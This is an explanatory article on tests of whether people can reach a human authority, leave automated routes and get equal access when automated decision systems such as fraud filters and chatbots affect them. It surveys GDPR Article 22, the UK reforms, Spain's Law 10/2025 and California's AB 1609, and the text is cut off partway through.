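# User agency tests for automated decision systems: reaching a human, leaving the automated route, and equal access to both

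## What the three tests ask

An automated decision system is software, with or without AI, that makes or largely settles a decision about a person, or that controls the person's access to whoever makes that decision. Examples include credit scoring, programs that calculate housing benefit, filters that block card payments, and the chatbot that a phone company puts in front of its complaints staff. These systems often give quick answers in ordinary cases, but a person with an unusual case may be unable to reach anyone with the power to change the outcome.

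User agency is the power a person keeps over an automated decision system and its results. In *AI governance beyond compliance*, Ravindra concedes that agency is far harder to quantify than what audits usually examine, but proposes that organisations measure it anyway, partly by checking whether users can contest decisions. Three pass-or-fail tests cover part of this idea. They check whether a person can reach a human with authority, whether the person can leave the automated route, and whether everyone has equal access to both.

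### Decisions and channels

A credit score determines a decision, or comes close to it, while a chatbot or phone menu is usually only a channel between a person and a decision-maker. Both are often part of the same automated route, which is the sequence of automated steps a person goes through to get a service, an answer or a decision. They are easy to confuse from the outside, but they need different remedies because someone has to overrule a bad score, while people need a way past a bad phone menu.

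Automated systems that only handle communication can also, in effect, make decisions. A chatbot that closes a complaint after two unanswered messages has in effect rejected it, and a phone menu with no option for a given problem turns away everyone who has that problem. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) addressed this by defining "automated system" broadly, to include systems that determine outcomes or aid decisions and also those that "otherwise interact with individuals and/or communities". It excludes only passive infrastructure, such as web hosting and data storage. Under narrower rules, a person may have the right to challenge a decision but be unable to get through the phone menu to use it.

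### The three conditions

1. Escalation: a person can move a case from the automated route to a human authority and get a logged resolution. A human authority is someone with the power, information, competence and time to change the outcome. A logged resolution is a record, open to the person concerned, of the request, the decision, the reasons, the date and the name or role of whoever decided. A system that lacks either half fails.
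2. Exit: a person can leave the automated route and keep the claim to the same service or decision, without requalification. Requalification means having to prove identity or eligibility again, or losing one's place, price, status or benefit, because one left.
3. Equal access: escalation and exit work equally well for all users, whatever they pay, whatever language they speak and whoever they are. Time, effort and outcome count here as well as formal entitlement.

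"Whoever they are" covers identity in two senses, membership of a social group and proof of being a particular person. Someone may have trouble with either or both.

Equal access is not a sufficient test on its own. A company that lets nobody reach a human treats all its customers alike, and it would be odd to give it credit for that. The equal access test therefore applies to reaching a human and leaving the automated route only when some customers can already do these things.

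### A frozen account

Suppose a bank's fraud system freezes a customer's account because the first wage payment from a new job matches a pattern the bank associates with stolen accounts. The customer is on the free plan, speaks little of the bank's main language, and has rent due in four days. The app shows a short notice and a chat assistant, which is the customer's channel for responding to the fraud system's decision.

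The bank passes the escalation test if the customer can ask for a person, a fraud analyst who can lift the freeze reviews the payslip and decides before the rent is due, and the customer can then open a record of the decision and the reasons for it. The bank can also pass if the analyst refuses and gives reasons, because the test concerns who can change the outcome, not what the outcome is. The bank fails if a friendly call-centre worker answers within a minute but can only read out the notice already shown in the app. It also fails if the analyst lifts the freeze but leaves no record, because the customer has to start over when the filter freezes the account again the following week.

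For the exit test, suppose the customer gives up on the app and goes to a branch. The bank passes if staff there take up the same case, use the documents the bank already holds, and leave the customer on the free plan. It fails if it makes the customer requalify, either by telling them to apply for a new account with a passport and proof of address or by offering help from staff only on an account with a monthly fee. Staff still have to check identity, because the freeze is about whether the person at the counter owns the account, but the bank fails if this check is heavier than the one the app would have required.

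In the same example, the filter freezes a second customer's account on the same day. This customer is on the premium plan, is fluent in the bank's language, and speaks to an analyst in ten minutes. The customer on the free plan gets a web form that is hard to read and a reply after nine days. Both formally have the same right to a review, but the bank fails the equal access test. To find out whether the plan or the language caused the difference, the bank would have to compare customers who differ in only one of the two.

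Something close to this happened in California in 2020 and 2021. Bank of America paid out the state's unemployment benefits on prepaid cards, and in the fall of 2020 it replaced its investigations of suspected fraud with a filter that automatically froze accounts based on a simple set of flags. According to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement*, cardholders could not report problems online or at a branch and spent hours on hold every day for weeks. The bank told them that agents were available around the clock, but its claims call centre was open for fewer hours. It often sent those who asked for help back to the state unemployment department for verification, although it had met the department dozens of times that summer and should have known it could not cope.

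Escalation failed in the telephone queue, and having to go back to the state for verification was a simple form of requalification. The announcement does not compare waiting times by language or social group, so it provides no evidence either way about equal access. The CFPB fined the bank $100 million, and a second regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, fined it $125 million. The bank also had to repay the money it had wrongly withheld and offer affected customers an individual review of their losses.

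### Exit and voice

Escalation and exit are separate tests, though both may look like ways of reaching a human. The reason for separating them comes from the economist Albert O. Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about what people do when a firm or an organisation lets them down. *Effective Voice* (Frey and Schneider, 2020) restates his distinction: exit is when customers stop buying or members leave, and voice is when they take their dissatisfaction directly to management or some other authority.

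Escalation is a demanding form of voice. Frey and Schneider separate affective voice, which expresses and persuades, from effective voice, which has "a binding effect according to transparent processes". They write about online communities, where their model of effective voice is the vote, but the distinction also applies to a bank customer, who has no vote. The star rating at the end of a chat is affective, while a request that obliges an analyst to decide is effective, because the analyst's authority makes the result binding and the record makes it transparent.

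Hirschman's idea of exit needs more adjustment for the exit test, because he meant leaving the firm. Leaving is little help to someone whose money the firm has frozen, and it was no help to the Californian cardholders, who had no choice of provider, according to the CFPB. In the test, exit means leaving the automated route while staying with the bank. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which applies Hirschman's concepts of exit and voice to AI systems, describes this narrower kind of exit in its example of a channel that lets vulnerable groups opt out of a publicly operated facial recognition system, which they can do without moving to another city.

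Either power can exist without the other. A customer might always be able to get a freeze reviewed but have to start with the same chat assistant every time, which is voice without exit. Another might leave the automated route by doing all their banking at a counter, but still be stuck with the fraud filter's decisions because the staff cannot change them.

Hirschman also saw that exit and voice affect each other, which bears on equal access. In one of his examples, a public school declines, and the parents who care most about quality and can afford private school move their children there. The public school then loses the people best able to point out what was wrong. A bank that sells human contact as part of a premium plan could have a similar problem, since the customers with the most leverage would stop using the chat assistant and stop complaining about it. This analogy gives a reason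 to look at who has exit and voice, not only at whether they exist.

Often neither is available. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of how harmful algorithms are abandoned, focuses on organisations' decisions partly because individuals find it difficult or impossible to opt out of many systems. People then tend to protest together. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) documents this among ChatGPT users who objected when OpenAI withdrew a model they were attached to. They relied on ChatGPT for work and study and did not believe their AI companion could move to another provider, so collective pressure was the only response left. Such protest may work for a large group with a shared grievance, but one person with a frozen account has no such group.

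### Explanation, oversight and accuracy

Knowing why something happened does not let a person change it. *Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback*, the part of the White House's Blueprint closest to the three tests, describes a patient who could not get pain medication because a hospital's software confused her medication history with her dog's. Even after she tracked down the explanation, the doctors were afraid to override the system, and she went without the medication. She had reached humans, but none of them acted as an authority over the outcome. The escalation test does include a small amount of explanation, because a logged resolution gives the reviewer's reasons for the final decision, but those reasons need not describe how the software works.

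Staff oversight of a system is also different from user agency. A bank may have analysts who check a sample of frozen accounts every morning and retune the filter, yet the customer may have no way to contact them. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, finds that research on human control of AI usually centres on the professional who operates the system, and argues that it should also matter whether the person subject to the judgment can question and reshape it. Ji goes further than the three tests by asking how people come to have their goals, which most work on recourse (ways to reverse an unfavourable decision) treats as fixed. That question hardly arises for a frozen account, since the customer wants the money back. It would arise for a student whom an AI adviser has steered towards a career, and the three tests offer little help in that case.

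How accurate a system is does not determine how much agency its users have. If a bank has five million customers and its filter wrongly freezes one account in a thousand each year, the filter is right about nearly everyone, but 5,000 people still need a way to get their money. The White House text argues for human fallback because some situations will cause any system to fail, however rigorously it is tested. It also acknowledges that a human alternative "will not always have the right answer", so a bank could pass all three tests and still make many mistakes.

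### The Blueprint and what came after it

The closest official precedent for the three tests is the principle on human alternatives, consideration and fallback, the last of five in the Blueprint of October 2022. Under it, people should be able to opt out of an automated system and use a human alternative "where appropriate", without being disadvantaged for doing so. They should have timely access to a person who can consider and remedy a problem. If that person overrules the system, the organisation should enter the new decision throughout the system and undo the consequences of the old one. For the bank customer, those consequences would plausibly include the late fee on the rent. Underserved communities should have equitable access to all of this, and organisations should publish average and maximum waiting times.

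The principle covers escalation, exit and much of equal access. However, its reporting duties concern aggregate figures, so individuals get no record of their own cases, and it does not address differences between paying and non-paying users. The words "where appropriate" also leave much open to interpretation, because appropriateness depends on what people can reasonably expect in a given context, and those expectations may shrink as automation spreads.

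The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy labelled the Blueprint a non-binding white paper that did not constitute government policy. In January 2025 President Trump rescinded the Biden administration's separate executive order on AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order* described the Blueprint as "likely no longer operative". The text is still available on an archive site, under a banner marking it as historical material.

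The Office of Management and Budget memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* sets minimum practices for federal agencies using AI that could significantly affect the public. Hunton's summary, *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, lists human oversight and remedies or appeals for affected individuals among the agencies' duties. The memorandum governs agencies' own use of AI, so it would not help a private bank's customer.

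Current law treats the three conditions separately. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, applies to certain automated decisions, while laws in California and Spain cover customer service channels. A US bill, the *AI Civil Rights Act* (2025), comes closer to combining the conditions. Senator Edward Markey introduced it on 2 December 2025, and congress.wiki, an unofficial bill tracker, shows no progress since. An earlier version, from September 2024, never left committee, according to GovExec (2025).

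The bill would give the Federal Trade Commission two years to write rules on when people may opt out in favour of a human and when they may appeal to one, both free of charge. It would require only a feasibility study for explanations. Companies could not retaliate against people who use their rights, which covers much of the exit test. But they could still vary price or quality of service where the difference is necessary and directly related to the value the algorithm provides to them. A bank might argue that customers who opt out should pay more because they cost more to serve. Companies could also still offer premium features tied to spending.

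The draft would require companies to publish their general disclosures in each covered language in which they do business, but its section on appeals contains no matching requirement. The customer with the frozen account could therefore read about the right to appeal in one language and have to appeal in another.

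## What gives a human reviewer real authority

The customer with the frozen account needs someone who can lift the freeze, and a job title is not enough to identify that person. By definition, a human authority has the power to change the outcome, access to the facts, competence, and time. A person reviewing a decision that a system or a colleague has already made also needs independence from that first decision. One person has to meet all these conditions on the same case. If a bank gives one employee the power to lift freezes and another the customer's documents, it has no human authority until the two employees talk.

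### The five conditions

A reviewer has power when their decision takes effect. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who disputes a diagnostic program's output. The program must let the doctor change the result, and the changed result must be the one that is used. An analyst at the bank lacks power if they can only recommend lifting the freeze to a team that never answers, or if they lift it and the filter restores it overnight.

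Access to the facts means seeing both what the system used and what it did not have. The bank's filter had a payment pattern but not the payslip that explains it. An analyst who sees only a risk score and a one-line reason code has no evidence to weigh against the score. More facts help only up to a point. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI-assisted decisions under UK law, points out that when a model predicts a future event, such as a loan default, the human has no better view of the future than the model. The reviewer can instead add facts about the present that the model lacked or got wrong.

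A competent reviewer understands both the subject and the system. A fraud analyst has to know what a stolen account looks like and what the filter's score means. Sargeant and colleagues discuss a design that puts a yellow flag on uncertain predictions. They assume that staff have been trained in what the flag means, since people struggle to interpret information about uncertainty. An untrained loan officer might think the flag marks a risky applicant rather than an uncertain prediction.

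Reviewers sometimes have almost no time for each case. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program picked out claims where the test did not match the diagnosis, and the doctors signed the rejections in batches. Cigna disputed the report and described the program as a way to speed up routine payments. The doctors were trained to judge claims, but they could not have read a patient's medical file in 1.2 seconds.

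An analyst who works for the bank is independent enough to review a decision if they did not make it, do not report to whoever did, and lose nothing by reversing it. The review fails if complaints about the filter go to the person who tuned it. It also fails if the bank holds every mistakenly lifted freeze against the analyst but never counts the customers it wrongly left without money.

A reviewer who starts from the system's answer can also lose independence, because people often go along with a model even when it is wrong. But the reviewer still needs access to the facts, including what the system found. One option is to show the reviewer the customer's documents first and the score afterwards.

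### Licensed clinicians

Some US states have written the competence condition into health insurance law. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets insurers use AI when they check whether a treatment is medically necessary, but the AI may not deny, delay or modify care on that ground. Only a licensed physician or other licensed health professional who is competent in the specific clinical issues of the case can make that decision. The law also covers access to the facts, since it requires the reviewer to consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

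The requirement of specific competence matters more than the licence, because a licensed dermatologist may be no better placed than a call-centre worker to judge a spinal operation. The law still lets insurers use software to approve care, which is sensible because patients rarely need to appeal an approval.

Other states have drawn the line in different places:

- Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial individually. The director must use independent medical judgment and cannot rely solely on a recommendation from another source.
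- Texas's SB 815 (2025) bars reviewers from using an automated decision system to make an adverse determination, even in part.
- Nebraska's LB 77 (2025) only prevents AI from being the sole basis for a denial.

Nebraska's wording is the weakest of these, because an insurer could argue that a clinician's signature gives the denial a second basis. Arizona's comes closest to the independence condition. But a licence does not ensure that a reviewer has enough time, and the Cigna doctors were licensed.

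### Article 22 of the GDPR, step by step

Outside health insurance, the best-known rule on human review is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It applies to private companies and public bodies and works in four steps.

1. There must be a decision based solely on automated processing, which means one with no meaningful human involvement. Profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics, can be part of it. A credit score can itself be the decision if a lender draws strongly on it, as the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA.
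2. The decision must have a legal effect on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.
3. The organisation may then take the decision only under one of three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, face further limits.
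4. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law has to lay down suitable safeguards of its own.

Regulators and the Court of Justice read the article's "right not to be subject" to such decisions as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone objects, although the wording sounds like something a person has to invoke. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, also describes the current law as a general ban with listed exceptions.

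The frozen account probably meets the first two steps. Software alone imposed the freeze, and losing access to a month's wages with rent due is a significant effect. The bank would then argue that it cannot run accounts without automatic fraud checks, or that the law requires them. If the bank relies on the contract, the customer can ask for a person, send in the payslip and dispute the freeze, but if it relies on a law against fraud, the customer has to look for equivalent rights in that law.

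The GDPR generally gives organisations a month to respond to such a request, and they can extend that by two months in complicated cases. A bank could meet the deadline and still leave the customer without rent money, which would fail the escalation test in the example.

### Token involvement

Article 22 applies only to solely automated decisions, so involving a human before a decision can take it outside the article. Human intervention after the decision is one of the safeguards that the article guarantees. A company that wants to avoid offering reviews could therefore have a clerk click "confirm" on every automated refusal and claim that the refusals are no longer solely automated.

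Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement. Someone who routinely applies the system's output without any real influence on the result does not count. The involvement must be more than a token gesture, and it must come from a person who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The guidelines set much the same standard for a person who reviews a decision afterwards, and add that this reviewer should consider any new information the individual provides.

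These guidelines cover the reviewer's power, access to the facts, and competence. They imply that the reviewer also needs enough time, since nobody can assess all the data without it, but do not specify how much. They do not require the reviewer to be independent of the first decision, and Article 22 requires only human intervention "on the part of the controller", meaning the organisation responsible for the data.

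Dutch courts considered when human involvement is only token in cases brought by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud. According to Uber, staff on a risk team in Kraków reviewed the software's signals, and at least two of them had to agree before an account was closed. The Amsterdam district court accepted this as enough human involvement in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. It found that Uber had not shown that the staff's role was much more than symbolic. Nobody at Uber had talked to the drivers about the accusations, and the company had not explained its reviewers' qualifications or knowledge.

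A second reviewer made no difference, because two people who look at the same signals without hearing from the driver lack the same facts. The Kraków staff may well have had the power to keep an account open. Uber lost because of the evidence on the other conditions, so a company that wants to rely on its reviewers must be able to prove what they know and what they did.

The Ola case involved even less human input. Ola's system docked drivers' earnings for trips it classed as invalid, and no employee took part. The appeal court treated these deductions as automated decisions, and took a similar view of the fraud scores and earnings profiles Ola kept on drivers. In both cases, the court mainly ordered the companies to explain their systems to the drivers. An explanation helps a driver prepare a challenge, but it does not provide a reviewer who has the power to restore an account.

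### The Digital Omnibus

Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, one of the proposed amendments replaces the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that organisations may make such decisions if one of the three exceptions applies.

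The Commission's proposal would also have changed the contract exception, letting an organisation rely on it even if a human could have taken the decision. At present, someone can argue that automation is not "necessary" for a contract if an employee could do the same job reasonably well. The proposal would have removed that argument, one of the few in data protection law that supports leaving the automated route altogether.

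The member states resisted the proposed changes to Article 22. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, welcomed an early compromise text from the Council of the EU, where the member states negotiate, because it appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure. A pro-automation submission in the German parliament's Lobbyregister (2026) complained that the Council's second text was practically indistinguishable from the current law and would leave the existing obstacles in place.

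The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a further draft dated 21 May, again opens Article 22 with the right not to be subject to automated decisions. It keeps the requirements to offer human intervention, hear the person's view and let them contest the outcome. However, part of the Commission's idea seems to survive in the preamble, which states that the fact that a human could also take a decision does not prevent an organisation from automating it. A preamble does not bind as an article does, but courts use it to interpret the article, so the argument about necessity could still weaken.

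EU member states agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October, and the Council of the EU announced it the same day in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* covers its treatment of personal data, AI training and cookies, and mentions no change to Article 22. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, and expects the European Parliament to agree its own in February 2027. Negotiations between the institutions can start only after that.

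A draft report from two of the Parliament's committees also largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions that an earlier draft proposed, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). A complete rewrite of Article 22 therefore looks unlikely, and the existing text applies for now.

### The UK's Articles 22A to 22D

The UK has already made the kind of change the Commission wanted, and gone further. Its *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains that these articles have applied since 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive.

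Article 22A defines the decisions covered, Article 22B restricts the use of sensitive data, and Article 22C lists the safeguards. Article 22D lets ministers adjust the scheme by regulation, including by specifying whether particular kinds of human involvement count as meaningful.

| | EU: Article 22 | UK: Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Allowed with safeguards |
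| Ordinary personal data | Contract, authorising law or explicit consent | Almost any of the usual legal grounds for using data |
| Sensitive data | Explicit consent or substantial public interest | Strict conditions remain |
| Safeguards | Human intervention, stating one's view, contesting | The same three, plus information about the decision |
| Who can redefine human involvement | Courts and regulators, through interpretation | Ministers too, by regulation |

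A British bank no longer has to show that automatic freezes are necessary for the account contract. It needs an ordinary legal ground for using the data, and it must then tell the customer about the decision and offer a human who can intervene. This makes the human review more important, because a British customer will usually have to rely on it, while a customer under the EU rule can also argue that the bank should not have automated the decision at all.

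Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". It does not define "meaningful", but anyone assessing it must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The parallel rules for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), use the same test. Commencement regulations (S.I. 2026/82) brought them fully into force on the same day as Article 22A. They cover only decisions with an adverse effect, while the general rules cover any legal or similarly significant effect, good or bad.

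The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on automated decision-making on 31 March 2026. The guidance describes the reform as a move from a prohibition to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance and sets expectations*. It also takes a broad view of what counts as a decision, as Wiggin's *Automated decision making* notes, which makes it harder for a company to describe its system as only a filter or ranking.

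Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* interprets human involvement for employers as requiring a person who can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. On that reading, a manager who checks a sample of rejected job applications at the end of the month is not involved in any of those rejections, because they have already taken effect. The check may still improve the software.

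The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* adds that many organisations use AI hiring tools without recognising that these trigger data protection duties. The law firm expected the ICO to finish the guidance later in 2026 and follow it with a statutory code of practice.

### Hard cases

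An agent who can only read out the system's answer is not a human authority, but can still refer the case to one. If the agent refers it to an analyst who can lift the freeze, and the analyst decides in time, the company passes the escalation test.

Whether a reviewer has enough time depends on what the person has submitted. One minute may be enough to see that the employer's name on a payslip matches the name on a blocked payment, even though that pace means 480 files in an eight-hour day and looks like token involvement. A minute is not enough for a medical history, or for a driver's account of twenty disputed trips. A fair quota would therefore let the reviewer set difficult files aside without a penalty.

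A reviewer's authority also depends on how much effort each answer takes. If upholding a decision takes one click but reversing it requires writing a paragraph, a reviewer with one minute per file has a strong reason to uphold it.

A human who approves a reply written by an AI may not have made the decision. If an analyst reads the file, decides to lift a freeze and uses software only to draft the letter, the review passes. If the software proposes a refusal and supplies the reasons, and the analyst only has to approve it, the analyst may never form their own view. Both cases could leave the same record, a letter with a name at the bottom. An organisation could tell them apart by occasionally inserting a draft with the wrong outcome and checking whether the reviewer stops it before it is sent.

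An escalation queue can also lead to another AI system. Pan's *The Escalation Path That Routes Back to the Agent* describes an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) with a tool for passing difficult cases to a human. The tool opened a support ticket. A second agent, which the support team had installed to manage its workload, sorted the tickets and sent those it could not resolve to a third. When the third agent was unsure, it used the tool for reaching a human, which opened another ticket. An audit six months later found that no person had handled any of the cases it sampled.

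Pan names no company, so this case shows how such a loop can form but not how common it is. Each team had a sensible reason for what it did. The support team's agent handled password resets and simple lookups, and Liu and Xu would also leave basic customer support entirely to AI. Another team had chosen the support queue as its route to a human when people still answered everything in it. The support team later added its agent without knowing that anyone depended on a person answering. The other team's statistics still looked perfect because they recorded whether the system had created a ticket but not who answered it.

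The queue fails the escalation test even if the last automated agent in the chain can reverse decisions, because the test requires a human authority. It would also fall short of the human intervention that EU and UK law require. Pan proposes measuring the share of escalated cases in which a human took at least one logged action before the case closed. That would have exposed the loop, but it would also count a case as a success if a clerk only changed the ticket's status. A stricter measure would count only cases decided by someone with the power to reverse the outcome.

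## Reaching a person in customer service

A customer who can't get past the chat assistant gets no help from an analyst with full authority over their frozen account. Most rights to human review cover the review itself, not how the customer reaches the reviewer. Spain and California have each passed a law on reaching a person. Companies have to comply with Spain's by 28 December 2026, and California's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

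### How a channel blocks access

Automated channels keep customers from reaching staff in several ways. An app may show no option for contacting a person, so only customers who think to type "agent" reach one. A phone menu may list choices that don't fit the caller's problem and repeat them when the caller presses nothing. A chatbot may transfer the customer to a queue that has already closed. Some phone systems hang up when the wait passes a set limit.

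Companies can make it hard to reach a person without intending to. They often judge a chatbot by its containment rate, the share of conversations that end without involving a member of staff. Customers who gave up count as contained, just like those who got an answer, so a team can improve the rate by making staff harder to reach. The team will not notice the harm unless it also checks how many customers come back with the same problem.

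In the first eleven months of the 2023–24 financial year, the phone system at HMRC, the British tax authority, disconnected nearly 44,000 people who had waited 70 minutes for an adviser, according to a January 2025 report by Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. The committee suspected HMRC of letting its phone service decline to push people online, which HMRC denied.

### Spain's Law 10/2025

The preamble to Spain's *Ley 10/2025* (2025), published in the BOE, the country's official gazette, describes people who call repeatedly and get conflicting answers from staff without specific training. According to the preamble, many complaints would never reach the consumer authorities if companies dealt with them properly.

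The law applies to suppliers of basic services, including water, energy, passenger transport, post, telecoms and finance, whatever their size. It also applies to other companies that sell mainly to consumers if they met any of three thresholds in the previous year: at least 250 workers, a turnover above €50 million or a balance sheet above €43 million. A corporate group counts as a whole, so a retailer cannot avoid the law by splitting itself up. Companies have until 28 December to adapt, although the preamble mentions six months.

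The main duties on access are these:

1. A company may not use answering machines or similar tools as its only form of customer service.
2. A chatbot or phone menu must let the customer ask for a person from the main menu, at any moment from the start of the conversation.
3. That person must answer in real time and identify themselves at the beginning.
4. A customer who is unhappy with the answer can ask for a supervisor or a quality department during the same conversation. If the transfer would take three minutes or more, the company may call back instead, but it has to do so on the same working day.
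5. The company may not end a call because the customer has been waiting a long time.

The fifth duty would have stopped HMRC's practice. The second deals with hidden options and circular menus, though a company could still put the option at the end of a long main menu.

The company must keep each of two waiting times under three minutes in 95% of cases "on average". The first runs from the start of a phone call until the company answers it "effectively", which means that the caller can explain the problem and ask for an operator. A recorded greeting does not count as an effective answer, but a voice bot that listens to the problem and accepts the request probably does. The second waiting time starts when the customer asks for an operator, and it also applies to chat.

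That wording combines two different measures. A strict reading requires 95 of every 100 customers to reach a person within three minutes, while a loose one lets the company exclude the five longest waits and requires only that the rest average three minutes or less. If 60 customers wait one minute and 35 wait six, the average is about 2.8 minutes and the company complies under the loose reading, although more than a third of its customers waited at least twice the limit. Regulators will have to choose between these readings, and companies will clearly prefer the loose one.

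If a customer claims to have waited forty minutes, the law puts the burden of proof on the company, which is sensible because the company has the phone logs. This may help customers more than the three-minute figure, since a company without reliable logs cannot show that it met the standard. The law also imposes duties concerning written receipts, official languages and the suspension of services during a dispute. Authorities punish breaches under existing consumer law.

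For the customer with the frozen account, the weak point of Law 10/2025 is that a sector's own customer service rules apply first and the law only fills the gaps. Banks follow a separate law on the financial system, which Law 10/2025 amends to raise its standards, and they answer to the Bank of Spain and other financial supervisors. Several of Law 10/2025's articles, including those on audits and penalties, do not apply to banks. According to the preamble, bank customers also cannot lodge a formal complaint by phone, because they have to supply contract details at the start. A Spanish customer could therefore phone about the freeze but would have to make a formal complaint another way.

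### California's AB 1609

California's law covers fewer companies and gives them more time. Governor Gavin Newsom approved it on 28 September 2026, and GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces the final text. The law applies to private businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual U.S. revenue and protects customers whose account address is in California.

A covered business may not pass off a customer service chatbot as a human, and must disclose that it is a chatbot if a reasonable person would probably be misled. During its regular business hours, it must let customers ask for a human agent on every platform where it provides customer service. It must then either connect the customer within 15 minutes or offer a specific appointment within one business day. Pharmacies may instead return a phone call within one business hour. Once an agent has answered, no single hold should exceed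 15 minutes, and total waiting time should not exceed an hour.

The law requires only a "good faith effort" to meet all these time limits, which a business makes by using "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance. A company whose customers routinely wait 40 minutes could argue that its staffing plan was sound but fell short. The law also excuses failures caused by unforeseen circumstances or emergencies, including information technology outages. A bank may therefore not have to provide a person when its app goes down and thousands of customers need one at once.

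The 15-minute limit does not apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail. A business also does not have to open a channel that it did not already offer on 1 January 2027. The law exempts hospitals' communications about care and billing, credit bureaus, lines for business customers, and telecoms and water services that already comply with the state utility regulator's rules. It also exempts services with a free option, which could exclude the customer with the frozen account.

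Only a public prosecutor can enforce the law. A customer who waits three hours can report the company but cannot sue under the law, and a prosecutor may not act on the report. The maximum penalty is $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. For a company at the revenue threshold, $10,000 is 0.002% of annual revenue. It is unclear from the text whether each blocked customer counts as a separate violation. If so, blocking a thousand customers could cost the company almost $10 million.

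### The two laws compared

| | Spain: Law 10/2025 | California: AB 1609 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Basic services of any size, and others above one of three size thresholds | Revenue above $500 million |
| Asking for a person | At any point, from the main menu | By a common command, menu choice or spoken request, in business hours |
| Time to reach one | Under three minutes on average for 95% of requests | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day |
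| A dissatisfied customer | Supervisor in the same conversation, or a call back that working day | No right to a supervisor |
| Long waits | No cutting off the customer | 15 minutes per hold and one hour in total |
| Standard of compliance | Company must prove that it complied | Good-faith effort is enough |
| Enforcement | Consumer authorities, or financial supervisors for banks | Public prosecutors only |
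| Sectors treated separately | Finance and telecoms, under their own rules | Hospitals, credit bureaus, and some telecoms and water services |

Suppose Spain's general rules applied in full to the bank with the frozen account. The customer opens the chat in the morning, asks for a person and gets one a few minutes later. This person gives a name but can only repeat the notice in the app. The customer asks for a supervisor, who calls back by the end of the day. If the supervisor can lift the freeze, the customer has the wages three days before the rent is due.

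Suppose the customer is in California and has a paid account at a bank large enough for the law to apply. The customer asks for an agent at ten and gets an appointment for nine the next morning, but the agent who calls can also only read out the notice. By then the customer has used up one of the four days. The bank has still complied, because the law doesn't require it to put the customer through to anyone else. The law mentions "escalation queues" only to include them in the one-hour limit on waiting.

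Neither law would guarantee that the customer reaches someone with the authority to act. California defines a customer service agent as a natural person who provides direct service or support, but does not require that this person be able to change anything. Spain requires suitable training and adds access to a supervisor, who is more likely to be able to lift a freeze, but it does not require the company to give supervisors that power. A company could meet the three-minute standard with staff who have no access to the fraud system.

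Both laws therefore cover the first part of the escalation test. Spain's is stronger on access because it gives a dissatisfied customer somewhere to go next and makes the company prove what happened. But Spain's access rules lack California's useful limit on total waiting time, which covers customers who reach someone quickly and then spend a long time on hold between departments.

### Objections, and how AB 1609 changed

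AB 1609 began as a statement of intent in January 2026. Its author's office described it in *Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur Introduces Right to Human Customer Service Act* (2026) as a balance that would let businesses keep automating while customers could still reach a person. The Communications Workers of America, a union that represents call-centre staff, sponsored the bill. By March it gave companies five minutes to connect a customer and capped total hold time at ten minutes. The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) accepted that customers can struggle to reach a human, but called these limits too rigid.

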